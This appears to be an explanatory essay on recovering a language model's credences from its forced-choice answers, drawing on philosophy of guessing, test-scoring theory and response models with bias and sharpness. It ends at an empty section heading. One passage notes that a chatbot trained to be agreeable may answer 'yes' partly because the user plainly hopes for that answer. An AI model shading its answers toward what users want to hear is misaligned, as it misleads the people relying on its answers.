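# Recovering a language model's credences from forced-choice answers: conditional questions and other designs

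## Credences, guesses and what a language model lets us observe

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is four times as likely as no rain. Researchers would like to have such numbers for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With these numbers, users could judge how far to rely on an answer, and evaluators could more easily tell a lie from a mistake, since a liar does not believe what it asserts.

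A model that has to choose between answers doesn't give a number for its credence. Suppose two models both answer "yes" to the question "Will it rain tomorrow?", one with a credence of 0.6 in rain and the other with a credence of 0.8. Their answers don't show which model is which. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, a forthcoming book on what makes credences accurate, discusses two people with these credences and points out that the difference between them shows only over many different questions. Recovering a model's credence from its choices also requires further questions, and most of the work is in finding them.

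### Terms

A conditional credence is the credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The usual way to calculate it is the ratio formula:

Cr(A | B) = Cr(A and B) / Cr(B), where Cr(B) is greater than 0.

If a model's credence in wind tomorrow is 0.4, and its credence in wind and rain together is 0.3, then by the ratio formula its conditional credence in rain given wind is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This formula comes from probability theory, and a model's answers may not obey it. Horowitz relies on the formula in one proof but leaves a full discussion for future work.

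A forced choice is a question that the respondent must answer by picking one of the options offered, without the option of "I don't know" or "probably". Inferring a credence from that choice requires a response model, an assumption about how credences turn into answers, including any noise or bias. The identified set is the set of all credences compatible with the observed answers under that assumption. In the simplest response model, a language model asked whether it will rain answers "yes" if its credence in rain is above 0.5, "no" if it is below, and either one at exactly 0.5. The identified set for a single "yes" runs from 0.5 to 1, so that answer can't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

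### Horowitz's two rules

The simplest response model is a special case of Horowitz's rule for guessing. She defines a guess as a forced choice between two propositions, and calls it licensed when the guesser's credences make it reasonable. In a simple question, which has no supposition, you may pick the option you have higher credence in. Under a supposition, you may pick the option with the higher conditional credence. If the two are equal, you may pick either.

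She illustrates the second rule with a pet that is either a cat or a lizard. You give cat a credence of 0.8 and lizard 0.2, because more people keep cats, and so you should guess that it is a cat. Now suppose that the pet is green. Cats are never green, your conditional credence in cat drops to 0, and the licensed guess is lizard. (Horowitz's draft puts the conditional credence in lizard at 0.5. It should be 1, since the pet is certain to be one or the other. The guess comes out the same with either figure, which is the rain problem over again.)

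A guess in this sense need not be something the guesser believes. Between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars I see will all be green Toyotas", the second is the better guess, although almost anyone would think it false. A choice shows how two credences compare. The options don't have to be opposites. One can guess between rain and a claim about something unrelated, such as how a weighted coin will land.

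The rules also stipulate that the guesser's only aim is to answer truly. Horowitz sets aside people who shade their answers to spare someone's feelings or protect a birthday surprise, along with anything that the wording of a question gives away. She also uses only two options, because with more, people may accept a lower chance of being right in exchange for a more informative answer. For example, "Yale" is a more informative guess about where someone will study law than "Yale or Harvard", but it is less likely to be true. A language model does not automatically meet these conditions. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable and harmless as well as right, so a chatbot may answer "yes" to the question about rain partly because the user plainly hopes for rain.

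In *Guesswork*, Horowitz reasons from credences to guesses because she wants to say when credences are accurate. She comes closer to the reverse direction in *Do credences model guesses?* (Horowitz 2024), which explores the idea that credences model our dispositions to guess, as other philosophers have taken them to model our dispositions to bet. She argues that one can think of credences this way, and treats whether one should as a further question.

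### Four numbers that go by the name of credence

An observer can see more of a language model than its choices, and researchers have treated at least four different numbers as its credence or confidence. The first is the probability of the answer token. Models work with tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and at each step assign every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "True" gets 0.75 after "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", the model's credence on this approach is 0.75. The second is the frequency of an answer over repeated samples, so "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 independent trials would indicate a credence of about 0.95. The third is the verbalised probability, which is the figure the model gives when asked how confident it is. The fourth is the latent credence, which nobody observes directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and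 Behavior in Language Models*, infer it from many answers as the single number per case that best predicts them all.

The four numbers need not agree, and it is unclear whether any of them measures a belief. The *Fight Club* examples come from Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), which examines the first three numbers and raises doubts about each.

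### Is there anything to recover?

Keeling and Street argue that when scientists write that a model is 75% confident, they mean it literally, as a claim about the same kind of mental state that people have. Part of their argument is by elimination. The statement cannot be shorthand for a claim about token probabilities, because researchers ascribe confidence about film directors as well as about the next token. Nor is it just a label for a useful, well-calibrated number. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% are true. Many of the scientists say that they want honest models, and they know that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This second step seems weaker than the first, because it covers only researchers who care about honesty. An engineer who just wants doubtful answers flagged doesn't need the flag to reflect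 a mental state, and Keeling and Street allow that some attributions may be non-literal.

They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because models learn to mimic human language and humans report degrees of confidence. Probes offer somewhat better evidence. A probe is a separate network that predicts, from a model's internal activity, whether the sentence the model is processing is true, and probes do better than chance. But a probe could do just as well by detecting a desire whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. And even a belief-like representation of true and false would not be a credence unless it came in degrees.

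Keeling and Street's third claim is that even if models have credences, present techniques may fail to track them. They object to verbalised probabilities because a model samples its tokens at random, weighted by probability, so any one report is only one of several it could have given. This is a reason not to rely on a single report. They grant that if nearly all of 100 reports fell between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer a confidence of around 95%, but that inference depends on counting answers across repeated samples.

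Counting answers has its own problems, because the counts depend on settings the user chooses. The best known is temperature. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of one over the temperature. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at temperature 1, the odds are 1.5. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 2.25, and the answer is "yes" about 69% of the time. At 0.25 it is "yes" about 84% of the time. Changing the temperature alone could therefore make the 0.6 model from the opening case look like the 0.8 model by this measure. Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the same model's answer is "yes" every time.

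Keeling and Street think that setting both temperature and top-p to 1 can repair this, because it leaves the probabilities as the model learned them. But they have a deeper objection that this doesn't address, which is that nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its credence. Horowitz's rules strengthen this objection, because someone who follows them with a credence of 0.8 in rain will guess rain every time, rather than eight times out of ten.

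One objection to using token probabilities as credences is that they attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed Fight Club, so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. One can add up the probabilities of the affirmative tokens, or divide that sum by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, but neither method accounts for words such as "probably" and "unsure". There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities also shift when the question changes from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". A forced choice between two labels removes much of the problem of multiple answer words, but doesn't address the sensitivity to how the question is worded.

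These objections all apply to reading a credence directly off one kind of output. They are weaker against treating every output as noisy evidence of a credence and then checking whether the inferred number predicts anything. According to one philosophical view, such a check is the right test for belief.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They trace the view to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It does not require that any particular part of the system correspond to a belief, or that the system be conscious or intelligent, so quite simple creatures may qualify. Lederman and Mahowald appeal to it because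 language models can invent new names for new things, which is hard to explain if a model is like a library and only passes on what people have written. They conclude only that, if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder quote a more demanding version from a 2025 paper by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system's beliefs and desires are those that predict its actions sufficiently well, assuming it is rational. Desires matter here because a "yes" to the question about rain fits a credence of 0.8 and the aim of answering truly as well as it fits a credence of 0.3 and a wish that the user take an umbrella. Horowitz can stipulate the desire, so that the guess is evidence about the belief alone. An experimenter has to fix the desire through instructions and careful design, and may not succeed.

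*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gives some evidence of how far language models' choices have the sort of pattern that an interpretationist needs. Freedman and Toni had eight configurations of four fairly small models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From each configuration's choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights predicted its choices on new pairs about 80% of the time. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most to them, but their answers agreed with the estimated weights only 61% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in estimating the weights, and a priority among attributes is not a credence. But the result is a reason not to treat a model's statements about itself as the standard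 for judging what its choices reveal.

There is also evidence that some models have no coherent credences. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested the models of that time on claims of indeterminate truth value and found that their probabilities broke basic rules of probability. This matters to an interpretationist, whose hypothesis is partly that the model is rational. Smolin and Wilder reply that people break the same rules. They care more about whether one number per case still predicts the answers, and they find that it does for the most capable models of 2026. They concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. He also argues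 that we talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, answers from separate conversations may not all express the credence of one believer.

Mentalists and interpretationists differ on what it means to recover a credence. On the mentalist reading that Keeling and Street attribute to scientists, a credence is a real inner state that helps to cause behaviour, and recovering it means measuring that state. A number inferred from a model's answers could then predict every answer and still be wrong, if something else inside the model produced them. A mentalist will therefore want to examine the model's internals as well. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity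 and use. For an interpretationist, the credence is the number that best predicts the answers, provided that it predicts them well enough, and if no number does, there is no credence to recover.

The two views differ in the same way when no further question can narrow the identified set. Suppose every credence between 0.60 and 0.65 fits all the answers a model has given about rain and all those it would give to further questions. A mentalist can still hold that the model's true credence is an exact number in that range, which questions can't reveal. For an interpretationist, the model has no credence more exact than the range itself.

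## What a single forced-choice answer reveals

The same answer can narrow the identified set by different amounts, and point to quite different credences, depending on how an observer assumes the guesser chooses. Horowitz assumes that the guesser wants only to answer truly. Many test designers have assumed instead that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks one at random, and some philosophers think a good guess should be informative as well as probable.

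### When truth is the only aim

If a model that aims only at truth answers "yes" when asked whether it will rain, its credence in rain is between 0.5 and 1. How much an observer learns from this depends on what they expected. If they at first thought every credence from 0 to 1 equally likely, their best estimate was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289. After the "yes", every credence from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, so their estimate rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation halves to 0.144.

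These estimates depend heavily on the prior, meaning the observer's expectations before the answer. Suppose the question comes from a hard set, on which the model's credences are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The same "yes" then suggests a credence of about 0.55. If the question comes from an easy set, on which the model's credence is always either 0.05 or 0.95, the "yes" shows that it is 0.95. The identified set is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the answer and the response model.

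A yes/no answer can only split the candidate credences into two groups, whatever the prior. An observer may need seven answers to tell apart 100 credences spaced one hundredth apart, even if each question divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible.

Even when a question offers more than two options, a model can pick one it thinks is probably wrong. On a question with four options, a truth-seeking model picks the one in which it has the highest credence. That credence must be at least 0.25, since four smaller numbers couldn't add up to 1, but it can be well below one half. For example, a model with credences of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 picks the first option despite having a credence of 0.72 that it is wrong. If every way of dividing credence among m options is equally likely beforehand, the expected credence in the chosen one is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/m. For four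 options, this is 25/48, or about 0.52.

| Number of options | Lowest possible credence in the chosen option | Expected credence | Chance that the credence exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2% |

The last two columns depend on the same even prior. Under that prior, when a model picks an answer from four options, there is a 50% chance that its credence in that answer is above one half.

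*A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966), a report on test scoring for the US Air Force, draws all the possible divisions of credence among three options as a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one option, and the centre represents equal credence in all three. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the best strategy is to pick the option whose corner is nearest. This strategy divides the triangle into three equal regions, and an answer reveals only which region the test-taker's credences are in. The usual penalty for wrong answers, 1/(m − 1) of a point for m options, leaves the regions unchanged but makes it reasonable to skip a question when all the options seem equally likely.

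The lower limits in the table hold only if one of the options has to be right. Someone who picks seven green Toyotas over a moon made of green cheese may have a credence of almost zero in both. But the choice still shows a credence of at least 0.5 in the Toyotas on the supposition that exactly one of the two claims is true. Horowitz imagines a student who answers every question on that supposition, knowing that a question counts only if exactly one of its two options is true. She argues that the supposition doesn't change the student's guesses. The credence in each option is the credence that both are true plus the credence that it alone is true. The first part is the same for both options, so the option with the higher credence is also the one the student finds more likely to be true alone.

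If a multiple-choice question has four mutually exclusive options and omits the correct answer, the model's credence in the option it picks could be tiny. Its credence in that option conditional on one of the four being right would still be at least 0.25.

### Tim and Jim

Further questions can usually distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.8, but Horowitz describes two people for whom they can't. Tim's credence in rain is 0.8 and Jim's is 0.6, and neither has opinions about anything else. The only question either can answer from his credences is whether it is raining, and both guess that it is, so their guesses never differ. An observer can't ask them to compare rain with coin tosses, because they have no credences about coins.

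Horowitz treats this as a difficulty about accuracy. If it is raining, Tim's credence seems more accurate than Jim's, but she assesses credences by the guesses they license, and theirs license the same guesses. She replies that one can assess a level of credence apart from the person who has it. If 0.8 and 0.6 are each paired with every possible credence in some false claim, 0.8 licenses the true guess whenever 0.6 does, and also in some cases where 0.6 does not, such as a pairing with 0.7. She compares Tim to someone with two dollars at a vending machine that has only one bottle of Coke left, where two dollars are still worth more than one even though the second may be no use there.

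That reply doesn't help anyone who wants to measure Tim's credence. The pairing with 0.7 works in theory, but an observer can use it only if Tim has a credence of about 0.7 in something. Whether an observer can recover one credence therefore depends on the guesser's other credences. If guesses are the only behaviour to explain, an interpretationist might go further and deny that Tim and Jim have different credences at all.

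Simple questions reveal only how a guesser ranks the options, even when the guesser has many opinions. Another of Horowitz's characters, Very Lucky Matthew, has credences about everything. His credence in any truth happens to be higher than his credence in any falsehood, but many of these credences are far from 0 and 1. Omniscient Susan has a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Yet the two guess alike whenever one option is true and the other false. A guesser's answers don't show how far apart two credences are unless something of known credence lies between them. Bets allow finer comparisons, as Horowitz notes, because one can vary both the odds and the payout.

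A language model may not have a settled credence behind every answer, even though its willingness to answer questions about almost anything makes it look more like Matthew than Tim.

### From test scores to credences

People who set examinations have long faced a version of this problem, because a student who doesn't know an answer may still pick the right one. A traditional remedy is the know-or-guess model. It assumes that test-takers know some of the answers for certain and choose at random on all the other items. If k is the share of items they know and m the number of options, then on average

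share correct = k + (1 − k)/m.

Suppose a language model gets 70% right on a test with four options per item. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then 0.7 = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = 0.6. Out of 100 items, the model knows 60, guesses on 40 and gets 10 of those right by luck. Testers often reach the same figure with the correction for guessing, which divides the number of wrong answers by m − 1, where m is the number of options per item, and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. Here that gives 70 − 30/3 = 60.

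The know-or-guess response model allows only two credences in a chosen answer, 1 and 1/m, where m is the number of options. With four options, the identified set for a single answer shrinks from all values between 0.25 and 1 to just those two endpoints. All of the added precision comes from the know-or-guess assumption.

Suppose a second model has a credence of 0.7 in every answer it picks. If it is well calibrated, it also gets 70% right. Applying the correction would suggest that it is certain about 60 items and completely ignorant about 40, when it is equally unsure about all 100. Looking at how the scores vary from test to test wouldn't help either. If the examiner draws the items at random from a large pool, each answer has a 0.7 chance of being right for either model, so their scores follow the same distribution. For any calibrated model, the expected score is the average credence in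 the chosen answers, and many different sets of credences average 0.7.

Massengill and Shuford worked out three conditions that must hold for the correction to be right about a particular person. Whenever the person guesses, all the options must seem equally likely to them. The person must never have more credence in a wrong option than in the right one, and their luck must be exactly average. Massengill and Shuford thought such cases very rare, but left it to later testing to show how rare. The model with a credence of 0.7 throughout fails the second condition on 30 items out of 100, because it favours a wrong option on those items.

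They also gave a more general equation. Let K₁ be the number of items on which the test-taker has most credence in the right option, K₂ the number on which the right option ties for first place with one other, K₃ the number on which it ties with two others, and so on. Then

expected number right = K₁ + K₂/2 + K₃/3 + … + Kₘ/m.

Items on which the test-taker favours a wrong option add nothing to the expected score. A student might favour the right answer on 50 items, have narrowed 40 down to two options that include the right one, and favour a wrong option on 10. This student's expected score is also 50 + 20 = 70, and the correction again gives 60 known items. Even K₁ doesn't measure knowledge in any strong sense, because it includes items on which the right option is barely ahead.

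Massengill and Shuford found that writers had used "guessing" to mean any answer given without full certainty, a choice between options that all seem equally likely, or a choice in which the chosen option seems as likely as at least one other. An observer can't tell from an ordinary multiple-choice answer whether the test-taker was guessing in any of these senses.

Open questions don't remove the problem, although test designers commonly thought they did. Someone who can think of one possible answer is in effect choosing between that answer and "something else", and someone who thinks of two is choosing among three options. When a chatbot answers "David Fincher" to an open question about who directed *Fight Club*, it may have considered any number of candidates, so there is no fixed m and no lower limit of 1/m on its credence in that answer.

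### Striking out wrong answers

A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options has partial knowledge, which lies between certainty and blind guessing. In 1965 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a paper on how well different ways of answering and scoring a test question reveal partial knowledge. "Partial knowledge exists," he wrote. "To detect it is necessary and feasible." He saw no need to separate knowing from guessing, and wanted test-takers to express how certain they were. Massengill and Shuford list him among several researchers who independently devised scoring methods under which test-takers score best, on average, by reporting their true probabilities.

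Coombs, Milholland and Womer had proposed a method in 1956 that keeps to plain choices. They asked test-takers to strike out every option they thought wrong. Each wrong option struck out earns one point, and striking out the right one costs m − 1 points. For an option with credence c, the expected gain from striking it out is

(1 − c) − (m − 1)c = 1 − mc,

which is positive when c is less than 1/m. With four options, a test-taker who wants the highest expected score should therefore strike out everything with a credence below 0.25 and keep the rest.

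A model with credences of 0.46, 0.44, 0.05 and 0.05 and a model with credences of 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 both pick the first option on an ordinary test. With elimination, the first model strikes out two options and the second strikes out three, so an observer can tell them apart. Excluding exact ties, a question with four options allows 14 patterns of elimination, compared with four ordinary answers.

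Elimination also fails to distinguish some sets of credences. A model that is certain of the first option strikes out the same three as a model with credences of 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. When a model keeps two options, an observer can't tell which it prefers, whereas an ordinary answer would show this. The observer could ask for both kinds of answer, or for the second-best option. On a yes/no question, elimination adds nothing, because striking out "no" is the same as choosing "yes".

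Researchers have since tried many ways of measuring partial knowledge in people. Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997), in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, applied seven of them to tests in four subject areas and found that none was best in every respect.

### Guesses that aim to be informative

When people can phrase their own answers instead of picking from a list, they rarely just maximise the chance of being right. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives the example of Latif, who has places at four law schools. Based on what past applicants did, your credences about where he will go are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" seems a good guess, and so does "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" seems strange, although at 62% it is more probable than "Yale".

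Their explanation is that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness. They measure how informative a guess is by the share of possible answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three schools of four, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out two. A false guess has no value, and the expected value of a guess is

(credence in the guess) × J^(share of possibilities ruled out),

where J is a number of at least 1 that represents how much the guesser cares about being informative. At J = 1 only truth counts. The guesser should then say that Latif will go to one of the four schools, which is certain to be true and reveals nothing about the credences. The truth-only model gets its information from the experimenter's refusal to accept such an answer.

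As J rises, the best guess becomes more specific:

| Guess | Credence | Share ruled out | Best when J is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four schools | 1.00 | 0 | below 1.67 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | above 10.25 |

We can check the last boundary directly. "Yale" beats "Yale or Harvard" when 0.38 × J^0.75 is greater than 0.68 × J^0.5, that is, when J^0.25 exceeds 0.68/0.38, or about 1.79. Raising both sides to the fourth power shows that J must exceed about 10.25.

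An observer who hears "Yale" and knows neither the guesser's credences nor J can't determine either from the answer. The guesser may have a credence of 0.38 in Yale and a J of 12, or a credence of 0.7 in Yale, 0.1 in each of the other options, and a J of only 2. Two guessers with the same credences can also give different answers, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard", if J is 12 for the first and 5 for the second.

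If the observer knew J, a specific guess would reveal more than an ordinary forced choice does. Suppose J is 5. "Yale" can then be the best guess only if adding any other school to the guess would multiply its probability by no more than 5^0.25, or about 1.50. So the credence in each of the other schools is at most about half the credence in Yale. Since the four credences add up to 1, the credence in Yale is at least 0.40. An observer who doesn't know J can conclude only that it is at least 0.25.

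Whatever J is, a good guess that includes one school must include every more probable school, since replacing the less probable school with a more probable one would improve the guess without making it less specific. Dorst and Mandelkern call this constraint Filtering and credit it to the philosopher Ben Holguín. From "Yale or Harvard", an observer can infer that neither Stanford nor NYU is more probable than either of the two, but not whether Yale or Harvard is more probable.

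What an answer reveals also depends on the question. The same person who answers "Yale" when asked where Latif will go should answer "no" when asked whether he will go to Yale, because they think there is a 62% chance he won't. So when a model picks one of four options, an observer can't assume it would say "yes" if asked about that option on its own.

When the options in a forced choice are equally specific, J doesn't affect the answer. Each option gets the same power of J, which cancels out, so the more probable option wins. This holds for "yes" against "no" and for a list of single law schools. It fails when a list mixes "Yale" with "Harvard or Stanford", or when one option is a more detailed version of another.

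The best-known case of that second kind is the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that people sometimes rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", which no coherent set of credences allows. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people are rating the statements as guesses. Suppose the question is whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, which gives four possibilities. The longer statement rules out three of them and the shorter one rules out two. With a J of 5, their formula favours the longer statement if the credence that Linda is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, exceeds 0.67. An observer who assumed that people aim only at truth would conclude that their credences are incoherent, when they may not be.

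### Disagreement about the formula

An observer who had measured J would still need the right formula, and this one has a rival. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts that guessers trade accuracy against specificity but thinks Dorst and Mandelkern measure specificity wrongly.

Skipper starts with a fair coin. On their formula, "heads" and "heads or tails" are equally good guesses when J is 4. But for a fair die with the same J, naming four of the six numbers is better than naming one or all six. Skipper finds this odd. He thinks that when every outcome is equally likely, there should be an attitude to risk that makes all guesses look equally good, just as a risk-neutral gambler is indifferent between a sure dollar and a one-in-six chance of six dollars.

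Skipper's other objection is that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula makes the best guess depend on the number of unlikely options, and he sees no reason why it should. Suppose that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and one other player has the remaining 1%. For anyone who cares even slightly about specificity, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". But if the last 1% is split among enough players, the formula makes "Woods or Mickelson" the better guess, because leaving out Mickelson then rules out only a tiny share of the field. With a J of 5, this happens once there are 157 players besides Woods and Mickelson.

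Skipper proposes to measure a guess's specificity by the logarithm of the ratio of the number of possible answers to the number the guess includes. The total number of possibilities then doesn't affect the comparison between two guesses, which resolves the golf case. When J equals e (about 2.72), all guesses about a fair coin or a fair die are equally good. The drawback is that some sensible-looking guesses are never best. If three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes it best to name the first two. Skipper accepts this, and it seems reasonable that someone who includes the second horse should also include the third, which is almost as likely to win.

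Suppose a guesser is exactly indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails". Then J is 4 under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula and e under Skipper's. Given the law-school credences, this person should guess "Yale or Harvard" under the first formula and "Yale" under the second. So an observer can use the coin to find J under either formula, but what they can infer about the credences from "Yale" still depends on which formula is right.

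### How people guess when the chances are known

One can test such formulas by asking people to guess when there is little doubt about their credences. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) showed people pictures of boxes, most containing 12 balls in four colours, and asked which colour would come out in a random draw. In one study, participants guessed for 13 different boxes, clicking on as many colours as they liked for each. After attention checks, 64 participants remained.

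Filtering held for 98% of the guesses, meaning that they did not name a colour while leaving out a more common one. Random clicking would achieve this only 41% of the time. That supports the inference from "Yale or Harvard" to the ranking of the schools, at least for people. Participants varied much more in how many colours they named. For a box with six, three, two and one balls of the four colours, about half named one colour and half named two. They saw the same box, so the difference must come from how much they valued a specific answer, from random variation, or from some other feature of how they guess.

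Quillien and colleagues also tested their own theory that a guess is a compressed summary of all the guesser's credences. In this theory, a listener who hears "red or green" takes those two colours to be equally likely, and each more likely than any colour left out. The speaker chooses the guess that would mislead the listener least.

The two theories make different predictions for a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one of a fourth colour. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, explains that the trade-off theory predicts mostly guesses of two colours, whereas participants mostly named one or three. "Red or blue" seems a strange guess because it suggests that blue is more likely than yellow, when there are as many yellow balls as blue ones. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't produce this pattern for any J, because it implies that if naming one colour is better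 than naming two, then naming two is better than naming three.

Across all the boxes, the compression theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the proportions of people making each guess, compared with 0.93 for the trade-off theory. But when each person was considered individually, the trade-off theory fit best for 27 people and the compression theory for 15. Laziness may explain part of that lead, since naming more colours took more clicks.

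The question format also mattered. In two earlier studies, people rated ready-made guesses on a scale from 1 to 9, and about half of them (21 of 38 in one study and 17 of 39 in the other) based their ratings on little more than the probability of being right. When 64 people composed their own guesses, probability alone was not the best explanation for any of them. An experimenter who learns how a respondent trades truth against informativeness in one format therefore can't assume that the same trade-off holds in another.

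A further study reversed the task by showing participants someone's guess and two boxes, and asking which box the guesser had seen. The ideal way to answer is to compare how often people make that guess when they see each box. If 60% of people who see box A say "red", 20% of those who see box B do, and the two boxes are equally likely beforehand, then a guess of "red" makes it 75% likely that the guesser saw box A. To infer a language model's credences in the same way, an observer needs the corresponding frequencies for that model.

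## What repeated answers and token probabilities add

Suppose an observer asks a language model 100 times whether it will rain tomorrow, and the model answers "yes" 90 times. The model's credence in rain could be 0.90, but a credence of 0.57 or 0.31 could also produce 90 "yes" answers. The observer can't tell which it is without knowing how the model's credences turn into answers.

### Counting answers and reading probabilities

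An observer who counts answers should ask the question in separate conversations, so that no answer can influence the next. If the model answers in a single token at temperature 1, the frequency of "yes" and the token probability of "yes" measure the same quantity. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 will usually answer "yes" between 84 and 96 times out of 100. Reading the probability takes one query and is more exact, but some commercial services return only text, so their users have to count answers.

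Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to turn token probabilities into a credence. They take the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probability that the model assents with the probability that it dissents:

credence in p = Pr(assent) / (Pr(assent) + Pr(dissent)).

The simplest version counts only two words:

yes-no ratio = Pr("yes") / (Pr("yes") + Pr("no")).

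Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, "sure" 0.05 and "no" 0.15, and the remaining 0.40 goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot predict the weather". The probability of "yes" alone would suggest a credence of 0.40. The full formula gives 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and the yes-no ratio gives 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Hofweber and colleagues regard the yes-no ratio as an approximation, and say that its accuracy for a given model has to be measured.

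The full formula needs a list of the strings that count as assent, and they don't provide one. They note that the list might have to vary with the question. They would leave out hedged or emphatic answers such as "I am quite sure that it will rain". It is worth testing whether a model's hedges match its credence, but the test would be circular if the hedges had helped to determine that credence. Instructing the model to answer only "yes" or "no" could avoid the problem, but this changes the text that the model is continuing and may change the probabilities too. Even "yes" can be represented by different tokens. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) adds up the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space.

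Hofweber and colleagues say their formula captures only revealed belief, the belief a model shows in its answers, and that it fails for a model that can lie. The formula also doesn't account for how often the model evades the question. A model that evades 99% of the time gets the same credence as one that never does, if both split their non-evasive answers the same way.

### A response model with bias and sharpness

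The same credence can lead to very different frequencies. With a credence of 0.8 in rain, a model that follows Horowitz's rules always says "yes", whereas one that samples its answers in proportion to its credence says "yes" 80% of the time. A simple response model covers both of these and the cases in between:

logit Pr(yes) = a + b logit(credence).

The logit of a probability x is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). It is 0 at a probability of one half, positive above that and negative below. The parameter a is a bias towards "yes", or towards "no" if it is negative. The parameter b is the sharpness of the choice. If a = 0 and b = 1, the frequency of "yes" equals the credence. As b grows, the model comes closer to following Horowitz's rules.

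To get from a frequency back to a credence, one subtracts a and divides by b. The odds of 90 "yes" answers to 10 "no" answers are 9, and ln 9 is about 2.20. If a = 1 and b = 4, the logit of the credence is (2.20 − 1)/4 = 0.30, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.57. Other values of a and b give very different results from the same 90 answers:

| Bias a | Sharpness b | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
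| 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 |

The observer can't tell which row is right by taking more samples. If 9,000 of 10,000 answers are "yes", the observer can place the probability of "yes" between about 0.894 and 0.906, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 from 100 samples with the same share of "yes" answers. For an observer who already knew that a = 0 and b = 4, the larger sample would narrow the range for the credence from 0.60 to 0.69 down to 0.63 to 0.64. For an observer who knows neither parameter, the identified set still contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1, because for each credence some a and b would produce the observed frequency.

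Repeating the experiment at different temperatures doesn't help either. When the answer is a single token, halving the temperature doubles the logit of its probability, which doubles both a and b. For example, a model with a = 1 and b = 4 at temperature 1 has a = 2 and b = 8 at temperature 0.5. The observer therefore measures the same sum, a + b logit(credence), at every temperature, multiplied by a known factor.

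### What training does to sharpness

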